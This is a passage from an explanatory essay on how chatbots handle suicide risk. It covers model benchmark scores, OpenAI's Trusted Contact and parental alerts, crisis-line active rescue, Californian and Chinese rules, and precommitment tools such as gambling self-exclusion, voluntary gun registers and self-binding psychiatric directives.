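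Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02 (lower is better). When the researchers used an OpenAI model to play the user and judge the replies, Sonnet's score rose to 1.9. Sonnet still ranked well, but its score depended on which model ran the test. Anthropic and OpenAI have each released several newer models since.

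Twenty-seven clinicians checked a sample of the ratings. Their scores correlated at 0.49 with the automated judge's and only 0.41 with one another's. The judge was therefore about as reliable as another clinician, but the clinicians often disagreed about what counts as concerning.

Developers test newer models, such as Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but they choose the test conversations themselves. Fable 5.1 did much worse in long conversations without the Claude app's standing instructions, so a business that builds on the model without such instructions may be offering a less safe version.

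How a company reports an improvement can also change how large it looks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of satisfactory replies rose from 77% to 91%. A company could report that as a rise of 14 percentage points or as a 61% fall in unsatisfactory replies.

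### Why a good reply is not evidence of fewer deaths

A reply can save a life only if the person reads it, does something different because of it, and is safer as a result. The scores measure none of those steps, so they would rise just as much if the better replies changed nobody's behaviour. Suppose 1,000 people at risk use a chatbot that improves by those 14 percentage points, so another 140 people get a good reply. If such a reply changes what one person in 50 does next, the improvement affects about three people.

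Scoring can also reward the wrong features. Graders can easily check whether a reply includes a helpline number, but they will struggle to tell whether the wording made the person more willing to call. A developer that trains a model to pass the easy checks could raise the model's score with a standard paragraph that users have learned to skip.

One of the 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. The log records what the chatbot wrote, but no one can tell from it whether a different reply would have kept that person alive.

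The largest companies have enough users to get better evidence from a randomised trial. If 0.5% of a high-risk group would die by suicide within a year, a trial would need about 300,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction in deaths. OpenAI's 2025 estimate implied that more than a million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

Researchers could not ethically give anyone a reply they knew was worse, but they could compare two that clinicians consider equally sound, such as one that offers a helpline at once and one that asks about immediate danger first. To compare deaths, they would have to match accounts to death records, which requires users' names and consent. People who hide their intentions from a chatbot would be among the least likely to agree.

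In a smaller study, researchers could ask consenting users the next day whether they had contacted anyone, put dangerous things out of reach or felt safer. Their answers would measure what people did after the conversation, but would not prove that a reply had saved lives.

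## Alerting another person

Sophie Rottenberg, the 29-year-old woman who confided only in ChatGPT, was a public health policy analyst who had left her job in Washington. NPR reported in August 2026 that she spent the summer of 2024 travelling and climbed Kilimanjaro. Around Thanksgiving, she first used the word "depression" with her parents. She died by suicide in early February 2025. Months later, her best friend asked to see her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with "Harry", a therapist persona in ChatGPT.

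Rottenberg had parents, a close friend and a therapist who would all have tried to help, but none of them knew how serious the danger was. ChatGPT recommended the 988 Lifeline, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. A warning would have given someone a reason to ask her about it, though nobody can know whether that would have saved her.

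### How Trusted Contact works

In May 2026 OpenAI began offering adults a way to have such a warning sent. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The user nominates one adult, such as a friend or relative, in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. If they decline, the user can choose someone else.
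3. Automated systems look for conversations about self-harm that suggest a serious safety concern.
4. When they find one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests ways to begin.
5. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation.
6. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text or app notification.

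The message gives only the general reason, that self-harm came up in a worrying way, and asks the contact to check in. It links to advice on having that conversation but includes no quotations or transcript. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

Human review matters more for an alert than for a helpline banner, because most of the people a detector flags may be in no danger and a mistaken message reveals something private to a friend or relative. OpenAI aims to finish its review in under an hour, but many of the Austrian patients' crises were much shorter than that. An alert is better suited to a danger that lasts for weeks, as Rottenberg's did.

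The short message protects the user's privacy but doesn't tell the contact whether the user has a plan, so the contact has to decide with little information whether to phone, drive over or call an ambulance. Marking the message with one of two or three levels of urgency would help them decide without disclosing anything the user wrote, though reviewers would sometimes choose the wrong level.

### Who an optional feature misses

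In September 2026 NPR looked into how ChatGPT users learn about Trusted Contact. The reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen a notice about it. A producer opened a new account and saw no mention of it during setup. When she asked ChatGPT about it by voice, it first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice mode. heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* adds that the feature is available only on personal accounts, so accounts provided by an employer or university don't have it.

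OpenAI also said that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact when someone writes about suicidal thoughts and serious distress. That person would still have to choose a contact, send the invitation and wait for an answer. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside found the steps simple but thought they would be harder for someone who was very upset. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, would prefer ChatGPT to offer the feature to everyone before any emergency, as a doctor's office asks every new patient for an emergency contact.

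A better prompt would still leave a selection problem, because people who already talk about their suicidal thoughts, like the members of Whiteside's peer support groups, find it easiest to name someone. Jennifer Lockman told NPR that people who have never shared such thoughts may be more reluctant to sign up. Rottenberg might well have declined, since she had hidden her thoughts from everyone she could have named.

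The effect of this on the feature's value is easy to underestimate:

share of at-risk users helped = share with an active contact × share whom the system and reviewers catch × share whose contact reaches them in time

As an invented example, suppose that 10% of at-risk users have named a contact, that the system and reviewers detect 70% of those users, and that the contact reaches half of the detected users in time. The feature would then help 3.5% of at-risk users. Perfect detection would raise that only to 5%, but getting half of at-risk users to name a contact would raise it to 17.5%. OpenAI has not supplied real figures, though it told NPR that it had seen "good adoption". It also has not reported how many alerts it has sent, how quickly they arrived or what happened to the users afterwards, so there is no evidence yet that Trusted Contact prevents suicides.

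OpenAI could publish the first two of those numbers without identifying anyone. Outcomes are harder to learn, but the company could ask contacts a week later whether the alert told them something new and whether they had managed to speak to the person.

### Alerts to parents

ChatGPT has sent alerts to parents since September 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains that a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and that trained reviewers check any sign that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm. If the reviewers see acute distress, the parent gets a message. OpenAI acknowledged that the alerts would sometimes be false alarms, but argued that alerting a parent was better than staying silent.

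In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts that ChatGPT knows or estimates to belong to someone aged 13 to 17. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) also announced alerts about eating disorders. The protections apply automatically, but the alerts depend on parental controls, which both the teenager and the parent have to opt in to (Fortune, 2026). Teenagers with the most to hide can therefore avoid the alerts by not opting in.

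OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists the other conditions. A teenager can link to only one parent or guardian. Parents never see conversations, and alerts are not real-time monitoring. Either side can unlink the accounts, but ChatGPT notifies the parent if the teenager does. That notice gives the parent a reason to ask what has changed.

Common Sense Media included the alerts in its tests of ChatGPT's protections for teenagers. In October 2026, the group's Youth AI Safety Institute reported that testers had explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, but no parent account received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. After the launch, ChatGPT also failed to give more than one in four of the crisis referrals the institute thought were needed,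 so a teenager could miss both protections.

Tech Times' *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives the most widely quoted result. The failure rate is not 448 in 450, because a parent needs one alert per crisis, not one per message. But if the testers had spread the prompts evenly over 15 accounts, a system that alerted each parent once would have sent 15 alerts, far more than two.

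OpenAI disputes the findings, saying that most of the testing may have started and finished before the parental controls were fully active (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). According to the help page, alerts can take up to a few hours to start after two accounts are linked, which could explain why the older accounts produced alerts and the new ones did not.

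The institute concluded instead that alerts depend on an account's history, not on how serious the latest message is. Its results fit both this explanation and OpenAI's. Testers could distinguish the two by linking a new account, waiting a day without mentioning anything sensitive, and then describing a crisis. An alert would favor OpenAI's explanation.

Even if OpenAI is right, a delay of a few hours is a weakness. Some parents will link the accounts because something frightened them that evening, and they may assume the alerts are already working. The institute has a reason to be lenient with OpenAI, since Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it reviews, but the institute still gave ChatGPT for Teens its worst rating.

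### When home is the danger

Alerting a parent relies on the parent responding with care. Some teenagers are in distress because a parent hits them, or because they are gay and expect their family to throw them out. For them, an alert that self-harm came up may lead to interrogation or punishment. Leaving the transcript out of the alert keeps the parent from reading the reason there, but the parent can still demand to see the phone.

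A controlling parent can insist that a teenager in this position link accounts, even though the teenager is allowed to refuse. If the teenager later unlinks them, the parent receives a notice, which reassures a caring parent but puts the teenager at risk from a violent one. The teenager may then stop telling the chatbot anything, although it may have been the only place where they could talk about what was happening at home.

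In the United States, doctors and teachers who suspect that a parent is abusing a child have to report it to the child protection authorities, not to the parent. OpenAI's help page doesn't describe a way to send a teenager's alerts to anyone other than a parent, and Trusted Contact is only for adults. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was exploring a way for teenagers to name a trusted emergency contact, but with parental oversight, so it would not help much if the parent were the problem.

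A safer design would let a teenager name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, without telling the parent who it was. Reviewers would also need a rule for cases where a teenager describes a parent as the danger. They could withhold the parental alert and send the case to someone trained in child protection. A few teenagers would make false accusations to stop an alert, and some of them would be in real danger, so reviewers should always take some other action when they withhold one.

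### Sending the police or an ambulance

Emergency services can be reached at any hour and can help users who have no one to name as a contact. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. A month later, when it introduced parental alerts, it said it was working out when to contact police or other emergency services about a teenager, for example if there was an imminent threat to life and it could not reach a parent.

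The company's position has been less explicit since then. When OpenAI described its police referrals in April 2026, it mentioned only threats to others. For users at risk of self-harm, it listed alerts to parents and the forthcoming trusted contact alongside its usual referrals to help. It neither repeated the 2025 policy nor announced a change, and it did not say what had happened to the plan for teenagers whose parents don't answer. A clear statement would help users, since someone deciding whether to confide in ChatGPT may want to know whether doing so could lead to a police visit.

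Crisis lines have had to decide for decades whether to send help without the caller's consent, which is known as active rescue. The 988 Lifeline allows it as a last resort when a counsellor believes that the caller is at imminent risk and won't agree to a plan for staying safe. It has said that under 2% of its contacts involve emergency services. Trans Lifeline, a peer support line run by and for transgender people, refuses to use active rescue because many of its callers have reason to fear the police.

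Most callers in immediate danger will cooperate. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Who Are at Imminent Risk of Suicide*, examined reports on 491 such calls. Counsellors got the caller to help keep themselves safe on about three quarters of the calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's collaboration on about a quarter.

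Ambulances probably saved some of those callers' lives. Nobody knows how many, because a caller who survived might have survived anyway, and researchers could not ethically withhold rescue from a comparison group to find out.

The harms are somewhat better documented. In the United States, police officers often carry out these visits. About one in five people in the Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings since 2015 had signs of mental illness. Most of those shootings did not begin with a crisis line, so the figure shows that an armed response is dangerous for people in a mental health crisis, but it does not measure how often a rescue ends in injury.

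A rescue can also end in a forced hospital stay. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) compared outcomes across doctors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where people brought in for evaluation see whichever doctor is on duty and some doctors commit patients more readily than others. Among patients whom some doctors would have committed and others released, commitment nearly doubled the risk of dying by suicide or overdose in the next three months. The paper suggests that losing housing or earnings may be part of the reason.

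That result applies only to borderline cases. For patients whom every doctor would have admitted, a hospital stay may well be lifesaving. But a company that sent police based on a chat log would produce many borderline cases.

Fear of hospitalisation also makes people hide suicidal thoughts. In *"It is never okay to talk about suicide"*, Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had concealed suicidal thoughts from their therapists, and about 70% mentioned fear of involuntary hospitalisation. The sample is small and includes only people who had concealed such thoughts, so it cannot show how common concealment is.

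Whether active rescue saves lives overall depends on how many people it drives away and how much the service would have protected them. Suppose a service's rescues save 20 lives a year. If using the service lowers a person's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, the benefit disappears once the rescues drive away 20,000 people. If it lowers the risk by a full percentage point, 2,000 are enough. More than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, so even a small loss of trust could drive away tens of thousands. But nobody has shown that talking to ChatGPT lowers anyone's risk, and if it doesn't, driving those users away causes no additional deaths.

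OpenAI's caution about police therefore seems reasonable for most adults who talk about suicide. It is harder to defend when someone describes an attempt under way and then stops replying. Privacy is no use to the person if they die, and an ambulance may be the only help that can arrive in time. A narrow exception for such cases would frighten off fewer people than a general policy of calling the police, particularly if the company published the rule and asked for medical help without armed officers in cities that can send it.

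### Legal duties to involve someone

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, applies to companion chatbots. Singer and Sheehan (2026) explain in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that the law requires companies to refer users to suicide prevention resources when there is a danger of self-harm, and lets users sue for damages. The law doesn't require companies to alert anyone else.

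A Chinese draft from December 2025 went further, requiring a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly brought up self-harm. Singer and Sheehan cite the legal scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse. Staffing would also have been difficult, because a provider would have needed enough trained people on duty for the hour of the week with the most such conversations.

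The final rules, which took effect on July 15, 2026, dropped the takeover requirement but kept the duty to contact someone. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says providers must collect the user's age and a guardian or emergency contact at registration. If a provider detects a threat to the user's life, such as suicidal intent, it must intervene and promptly notify the guardian or emergency contact. In City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the rules (2026), the same article makes protecting users' privacy a condition, but it doesn't specify what the notification should contain or require a human to check it first.

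| Law or feature | Who gets the message | When |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Contact | An adult the user chose | If the user set it up and reviewers agree |
| ChatGPT's parental alerts | The linked parent | If both linked accounts and reviewers agree |
| California's SB 243 | Only the user, who gets crisis resources | Whenever there is a danger of self-harm |
| China's 2026 rules | A guardian or emergency contact | Whenever the provider detects a clear threat to life |

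Trusted Contact is so limited because users have to look for the setting. Collecting a contact from everyone at registration largely solves that problem but creates others. Just to complete the form, a user may name someone they would never want told about a crisis, or may give details that don't work. People who know that the company must notify their family also have a strong reason to keep quiet. For a teenager whose guardian is violent, the rules offer no more protection than OpenAI's alerts do.

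The duty also applies only to services that offer continuing emotional interaction, not to question-answering, work or education tools. Rottenberg was using a general chatbot as a therapist, and it isn't obvious whether the rules would cover that. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation harms someone's life or health. That is a trivial amount for a large company, though regulators can also suspend a service.

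Companies can avoid the duty by withdrawing the product. On the day the rules took effect, Xinhua (2026) reported that three major Chinese platforms, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, had recently announced they were suspending their AI agent features. If they did so because of the rules, some lonely users lost a companion as a result, and whether that made them safer depends on what they turned to instead.

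The nearest older model is a clinician's duty to break confidentiality, which is weaker than many people assume. The best-known American case, Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), concerned a patient who threatened another person. Two years later, in Bellah v. Greenson, a California appeal court declined to extend the duty to warn to cases where the patient is a danger only to herself, but held that therapists could still be liable for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a suicide. US health privacy rules let clinicians tell someone who can help prevent a serious and imminent threat to a patient, but don't require it. In Britain, the General Medical Council advises doctors to usually respect an adult patient's refusal to let them share information, even if the patient is at risk of death, as long as nobody else is. That advice applies to patients who have the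 mental capacity to decide, which someone in a suicidal crisis may lack.

These rules leave room for judgement because clinicians can learn enough about a patient to exercise it. A psychiatrist can ask the patient who would be safe to call, watch how they react, explain what the relative will hear and see them again within days. OpenAI's reviewers read a conversation and decide whether to send a message, but they don't speak to the user as part of the process, as the company describes it. China's rules require companies to alert someone, a decision usually left to a clinician's discretion, even though the companies know much less about the person.

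## Protections people choose in advance

Someone who names a trusted contact while feeling well is deciding in advance what should happen during a bad period. This is called precommitment, and writers on the subject usually explain it with a story from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He plugged his crew's ears with wax, had them tie him to the mast, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. He did beg, and they kept rowing until the ship was out of earshot.

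Ulysses had two advantages that most people lack. He knew in advance what he would want once he heard the song, and his crew knew when to untie him because the danger was limited to one stretch of sea.

### Why preferences reverse

Psychologists use a simple formula to describe how someone can prefer one thing today and the opposite next week:

V = A/(1 + kD)

V is what a reward is worth to a person now, A is the reward's size, D is the delay before it arrives, and k is the rate at which the person discounts delayed rewards. Suppose k is 1 per day and the person can have either a reward of 50 or a reward of 100 that arrives three days later.

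| Days until the smaller reward | Value of the 50 now | Value of the 100 now | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 7.1 | Larger |
| 2 | 16.7 | 16.7 | Neither |
| 0 | 50 | 25 | Smaller |

Ten days ahead, the person wants to wait for the larger reward, but they take the smaller one when it is within reach. If they instead discounted future rewards by a fixed percentage per day, both rewards would gain value by the same percentage each day as they came closer, and the preference would never reverse.

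In this example, the person has to commit more than two days ahead, while they still prefer the larger reward. The commitment doesn't have to be unbreakable. Suppose that they can cancel it at the moment of temptation, but have to wait two days before they can collect the 50. The 50 is then worth only 16.7 to them, against 25 for the larger reward, so they have no reason to cancel. Any wait longer than a day would be enough. (Most people discount money far more slowly than this. A rate of 1 per day just keeps the arithmetic short.)

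The formula fits addiction fairly well, because a drink or a bet is much the same next week as today but is harder to resist as it gets closer. Gamstop (2026), which runs Britain's register for people who bar themselves from online gambling, reported a similar pattern during the football World Cup. Registrations typically fell while England were playing and rose afterwards, especially on the next working day. Losing money probably also prompted some of those registrations.

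The formula fits a suicidal crisis less well because it accounts only for changes in delay. A person in despair who can't imagine feeling better may give the future no value at all, and may not see options they could have listed a day earlier. A delay can still protect them by giving their mood time to lift, rather than by making a temptation more distant. They may also need another person to notice the crisis, since it doesn't arrive on a known date like a football match.

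### Gambling: registers, blocks and loss limits

Gamblers who self-exclude ask operators to turn them away. In Sweden, a government authority runs a national self-exclusion register, Spelpaus, which covers every licensed operator. Users choose to exclude themselves for one, three, six or 12 months, and licensed sites check each login against the register.

*Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023) surveyed 1,505 Swedes who had gambled in the past year. Nine percent had used the self-exclusion register Spelpaus. The share was about 27% among respondents whose answers indicated moderate-risk or problem gambling, so the register reaches many of the people who need it.

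However, 49% of those who had excluded themselves gambled during the exclusion. That figure overstates how often the register failed, because it includes people who placed a single bet or bought lottery tickets from a grocery shop, which Spelpaus doesn't cover. Online casinos were the most common choice, and foreign sites without a Swedish licence don't have to check the register. *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder*, a study of patients at a Swedish clinic, found that those who gambled despite Spelpaus more often had other psychiatric conditions. The register may therefore work least well for the people in most difficulty.

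Many people accept long restrictions. Gamstop had 614,738 people registered in July 2026, and more than half had chosen the maximum of five years. In Australia, ACMA's *BetStop* (2026) counts 54,859 registrations by the end of 2025, of which 35,135 were still active. The other 19,724 people had either completed their exclusion or cancelled it early. Regulators could learn more about how long exclusions should last if they published separate figures for those two groups.

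The evidence on outcomes is encouraging but mostly lacks comparison groups. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a 2024 review, describes a study in which gamblers had fewer symptoms six months after excluding themselves. The one in five who tried to breach the exclusion improved less. People tend to sign up when their gambling is at its worst, so some would have improved anyway.

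Most British banks let customers block card payments to gambling businesses, and most then wait 48 or 72 hours before lifting the block when a customer switches it off. Gamstop warns that the block doesn't stop payments to businesses registered under the wrong payment category.

Binding loss limits are milder than a self-imposed ban, because the person can keep gambling until they have lost a sum they chose beforehand. To be binding, a limit has to be easy to lower and slow to raise. British rules make online customers wait at least 24 hours for a higher limit, and then confirm that they still want it. A limit with one company doesn't restrict losses at another, so a limit across all operators would protect people better. It still wouldn't cover foreign sites.

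### Registers that stop a person buying a gun

Fredrick Vars, a law professor at the University of Alabama, proposed in 2013 that people should be able to bar themselves from buying a gun. He later developed the idea with Ian Ayres of Yale, and they presented it as a form of gun control that libertarians could accept, since it restricts only people who ask to be restricted. Washington State opened the first register in 2019. Virginia, Utah, Delaware and Colorado have since passed similar laws, according to KUNC's *Colorado’s ‘do not sell’ firearms registry on pace to go live* (2026). Supporters call the measure Donna's Law, after Donna Nathan, a New Orleans woman with bipolar disorder who died by suicide in 2018.

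A person who has joined a voluntary do-not-sell register fails the background check when trying to buy a gun from a licensed dealer. The preamble to the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado Voluntary Do-Not-Sell Act* (2025) cites a study in which recent gun buyers died by suicide at 57 times the overall rate. Part of that difference must come from people who bought a gun because they were already suicidal, and a register could prevent those purchases.

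Very few people have signed up for the registers that block them from buying guns. The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence, found a total of 132 users in Washington, Utah and Virginia, or about one for every 150,000 residents. Even if one in a hundred of them would otherwise have died by suicide each year, the registers could have prevented only one or two deaths annually, which is too few for any study to detect.

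Poor administration explains some of the low uptake. Washington at first required people to register in person at a courthouse, and The Trace (2020) reported that many of the responsible officials didn't know about the law or didn't have the forms. The state allowed online registration in 2023, and a record 13 people signed up that year. Doctors often haven't heard of the registers either. *Mitigating Firearm Suicide with Trusted Messengers in Health Care* (Ulrich and Devaney, 2025) discusses a survey of Virginia psychiatrists in which more than 90% were unaware of their state's register, though more than 80% thought it a useful tool.

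Better publicity would not solve every problem, because the registers do not deal with guns a person already owns (The Trace, 2021). A gun owner who worries about a future crisis would need to store the guns elsewhere or give someone else the key.

The National Rifle Association objects instead that getting off these lists has proven "exceedingly difficult", as quoted by Bearing Arms (2025), a pro-gun news site. The Trace found that 13 of the 132 users had left, after minimum periods that ranged from a week in Washington to about six months in Utah. Those figures don't show how many others tried and failed to leave, but none of these waiting periods is permanent. Colorado also destroys its records of a waiver once the waiver ends.

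### Consenting in advance to psychiatric treatment

In a psychiatric advance directive, a person who is well writes down how they want to be treated if they become too ill to decide. Most record preferences, such as which medicine or hospital to avoid, but a self-binding directive authorises staff to admit or treat the person even if they refuse at the time. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, adds that the person cannot revoke such a directive in the circumstances it was written for.

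Many people with bipolar disorder support self-binding directives. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 932 people through a British charity and found that 77% were in favour. Most supporters who gave a reason said that illness distorts their thinking. The survey reached only a small, self-selected part of the charity's mailing list, so the true level of support could be quite different.

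Few people have written a self-binding directive, even where the law provides for it. Dutch law has done so since 2008, but *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports that very few patients complete a directive and that staff rarely provide compulsory care on the basis of one. The legal procedure is slow and complicated, which is a serious defect because directives are meant to allow early treatment.

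Van Melle and colleagues interviewed 21 people, nearly all of whom had a directive or had worked with patients who did. One patient said that without the directive she could not be admitted in time, because she never became dangerous enough to meet the ordinary legal test. Some patients accepted treatment voluntarily when someone reminded them of what they had written. Others were disappointed because staff did not follow the directive or could not find it during the crisis.

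The best trial evidence concerns directives that only record preferences. Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, randomly assigned 394 French patients with severe mental illness to either usual care or an offer of help writing a directive. The helpers were peer workers, who have been psychiatric patients themselves. Over the next year, 27.0% of the patients offered help were admitted compulsorily, compared with 39.9% of the others.

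That difference amounts to about 25 patients. Staff followed a directive during a crisis for only 22 of the patients offered help, so the directives would not explain the whole difference even if each one had prevented a compulsory admission. The conversations with peer workers probably helped too. The share of patients admitted, voluntarily or not, did not differ significantly between the groups. The trial therefore suggests that planning ahead makes treatment less coercive, but it can't show whether binding oneself to treatment prevents harm.

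### Four design choices

| Protection | How it ends |
|---|---|
| Spelpaus | The chosen period of one to 12 months runs out |
| British bank blocks | Usually 48 or 72 hours after the customer switches the block off |
| Virginia's gun register | 21 days after the person applies to leave |
| Colorado's gun register | 30 days after the state accepts the request; chosen contacts hear within 24 hours |
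| Self-binding directive | The person can revoke it when well, but not in the crisis it describes |

The designer first has to decide who may start the restriction. If a relative can start it, the restriction is no longer precommitment. Colorado verifies each applicant's identity, and Virginia made it a crime to add someone else to the list. Neither measure shows whether a husband or a doctor pressured the person into applying. A private conversation with someone independent could, but each extra step will put off some people who want to register.

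The next choice is how long people must wait to be released from a restriction. The delay should outlast most crises, but a very long one will discourage people from signing up. A fixed restriction can run out in the middle of a crisis, so it is safer to keep the restriction in place until the person asks to leave. But if release is automatic 30 days after the request, someone who was calm when they applied may be in crisis when they regain access to guns. Asking the person to confirm at the end of the wait, as the British rules on loss limits do, would catch some of these cases.

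Someone must also be able to release the person from the protection. If only the person can do this, after a delay, nobody else can abuse the power. A friend or clinician can respond to circumstances, but may be unavailable, easily persuaded or controlling. Colorado avoids most of this problem by telling the chosen contacts about a request to leave without letting them veto it.

People sometimes change their minds for good reasons. A woman who registered during a depression might recover and then want a gun because an ex-partner is threatening her. A patient might learn that the drug named in their directive has damaged their kidneys. If Ulysses had begged for release because the ship was on fire, the crew should have untied him, since his order covered only the pleading he had predicted. A fair exception would therefore require a new reason that the person did not foresee, and would let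 someone independent judge it quickly.

### Applying this to chatbots

A user can remove a trusted contact from ChatGPT almost at once. According to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*, the user selects "Remove" in settings and completes a confirmation step. The instructions mention no waiting period. A contact who asks OpenAI's support team to remove them may have to wait up to a week.

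Trusted Contact is a weak form of precommitment because a user in crisis can, in a minute, remove the contact they chose when they were well. OpenAI sends the former contact a brief notice, which might prompt a worried friend to call, but the friend could also take it as a sign of a quarrel. Changing a contact's phone number also requires removing them and sending a new invitation, so the user has no contact until the person accepts.

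OpenAI could let users choose a delay when they set up the feature. If someone chose 72 hours, the contact would keep receiving alerts for three days after the user asked to remove them. Because a trusted partner can become violent, users should also be able to stop alerts to a dangerous contact immediately, and ChatGPT could then offer to alert someone else. A few people in crisis would use this option dishonestly, but that is better than telling an abuser that their victim is suicidal.

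The same approach could work for other settings. Someone recovering from an eating disorder could tell a chatbot not to discuss calorie targets, and make that restriction take three days to undo. Someone whose distress escalates at night could limit late conversations while keeping access to crisis help. These restrictions would suit people with recurring, predictable urges, for which the discounting formula works best.

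They would also fail as Spelpaus does, because the person could open a different company's chatbot. A shared register would prevent some of this, but companies would have to share a list of people with eating disorders or suicidal thoughts, and few users would want to be on it. A lock on the user's own phone that covered several apps would protect privacy better.

### Which self has authority?

If someone agrees to a protection while calm but refuses it in a crisis, someone has to decide which choice counts, and philosophers have defended both.

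In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin gave priority to the earlier self. He argued that a competent person's decision keeps its authority after they lose the ability to make a new one, because it expresses their own idea of how their life should go. Philosophers call this precedent autonomy. Dworkin was writing mainly about dementia. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that carers owe their first duty to the patient as they are now, whose interests may have changed.

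Dresser's objection is weaker for bipolar disorder. Unlike a person with dementia, someone who has been manic usually recovers, lives with the consequences, and can judge what others did on their instructions and rewrite the directive. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, argue that a person who knows mania will almost certainly do them enormous damage may reasonably ask people they trust to enforce treatment.

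Derek Parfit's work on personal identity raises another challenge. Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character, and that this connection comes in degrees. If mania weakens it enough, the earlier self may have no more right to bind the later one than to bind a stranger. The legal scholar Elyn Saks examined a "different person" test of this kind in *Competency to Refuse Psychotropic Medication*, and one problem she lists is which self to prefer. The manic self would likewise have no right to spend the earlier self's savings or ruin the earlier self's marriage, so the argument gives outsiders a reason to intervene as well as a reason to hold back.

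Many people take the middle position that the earlier decision governs only while the person lacks the capacity to decide. This is the easiest view to defend, but it can defeat the purpose of a self-binding directive, which is to start treatment before the person becomes severely ill. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that such contracts usually apply when the patient is probably still legally competent. Staff who enforce one at that stage override a refusal that would normally be valid.

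The economist Thomas Schelling doubted that outsiders can always tell which of a person's conflicting selves is authentic. Someone who swears off cigarettes in the morning and wants one at night may be sincere both times. Schelling's doubt seems right, and it is a good reason to prefer delays to permanent restrictions. A bank that takes 72 hours to lift a gambling block can treat a wish that lasts three days as better evidence of what the customer wants than one that lasts ten minutes, without having to decide which self is authentic.

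A delay cannot settle cases of forced treatment, which happens immediately or not at all. In those cases, a person's earlier instructions should override their current refusal if they have been through the same kind of episode before, described it specifically, and predicted that they would refuse. A person who has never been manic knows much less about what they are agreeing to give up. If someone still wants to end the arrangement after the episode has passed, they should be able to. Their earlier decision took priority only because they were well when they made it, and now they are well again.

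## Autonomy objections to protections that cannot be switched off

Most people who encounter a bridge barrier or a chatbot's refusal have not agreed to let others overrule them, unlike someone who writes a self-binding directive. A protection that cannot be switched off therefore needs a justification that doesn't depend on consent, and philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether one exists.

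### Competent adults may choose risk

The classic objection comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill's harm principle allows society to coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. If someone's conduct affects only themselves, others may advise them, try to persuade them or avoid them, but may not force them to stop.

Mill tested the principle on a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an officer may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If harm is possible but not certain, the officer should warn him and let him decide. Mill made an exception for children and for anyone delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. Many people in a suicidal crisis fit that exception, so even his principle would allow turning them back, though it doesn't explain how the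 officer could tell that they fit it.

In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed Mill's exceptions into a test of whether a choice is voluntary enough to count as the person's own, not whether it is wise. Misinformation, compulsion, alcohol and strong excitement make a choice less voluntary. Under this test, the state may interfere with a dangerous choice that is substantially non-voluntary, or interfere briefly to find out whether it is.

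Feinberg imagines a patient asking a doctor for a harmful drug. If the patient thinks the drug is harmless, a refusal protects him from his own mistake. If he says he wants to be harmed, the request is so odd that the doctor may presume something has impaired his judgement, though the patient could in principle convince an impartial panel that his judgement is unimpaired. The hardest case is a patient who says the pleasure is worth the risk. Feinberg would usually let him have the drug, because a state that could declare his philosophy of life "sick" would be sure to misuse that power.

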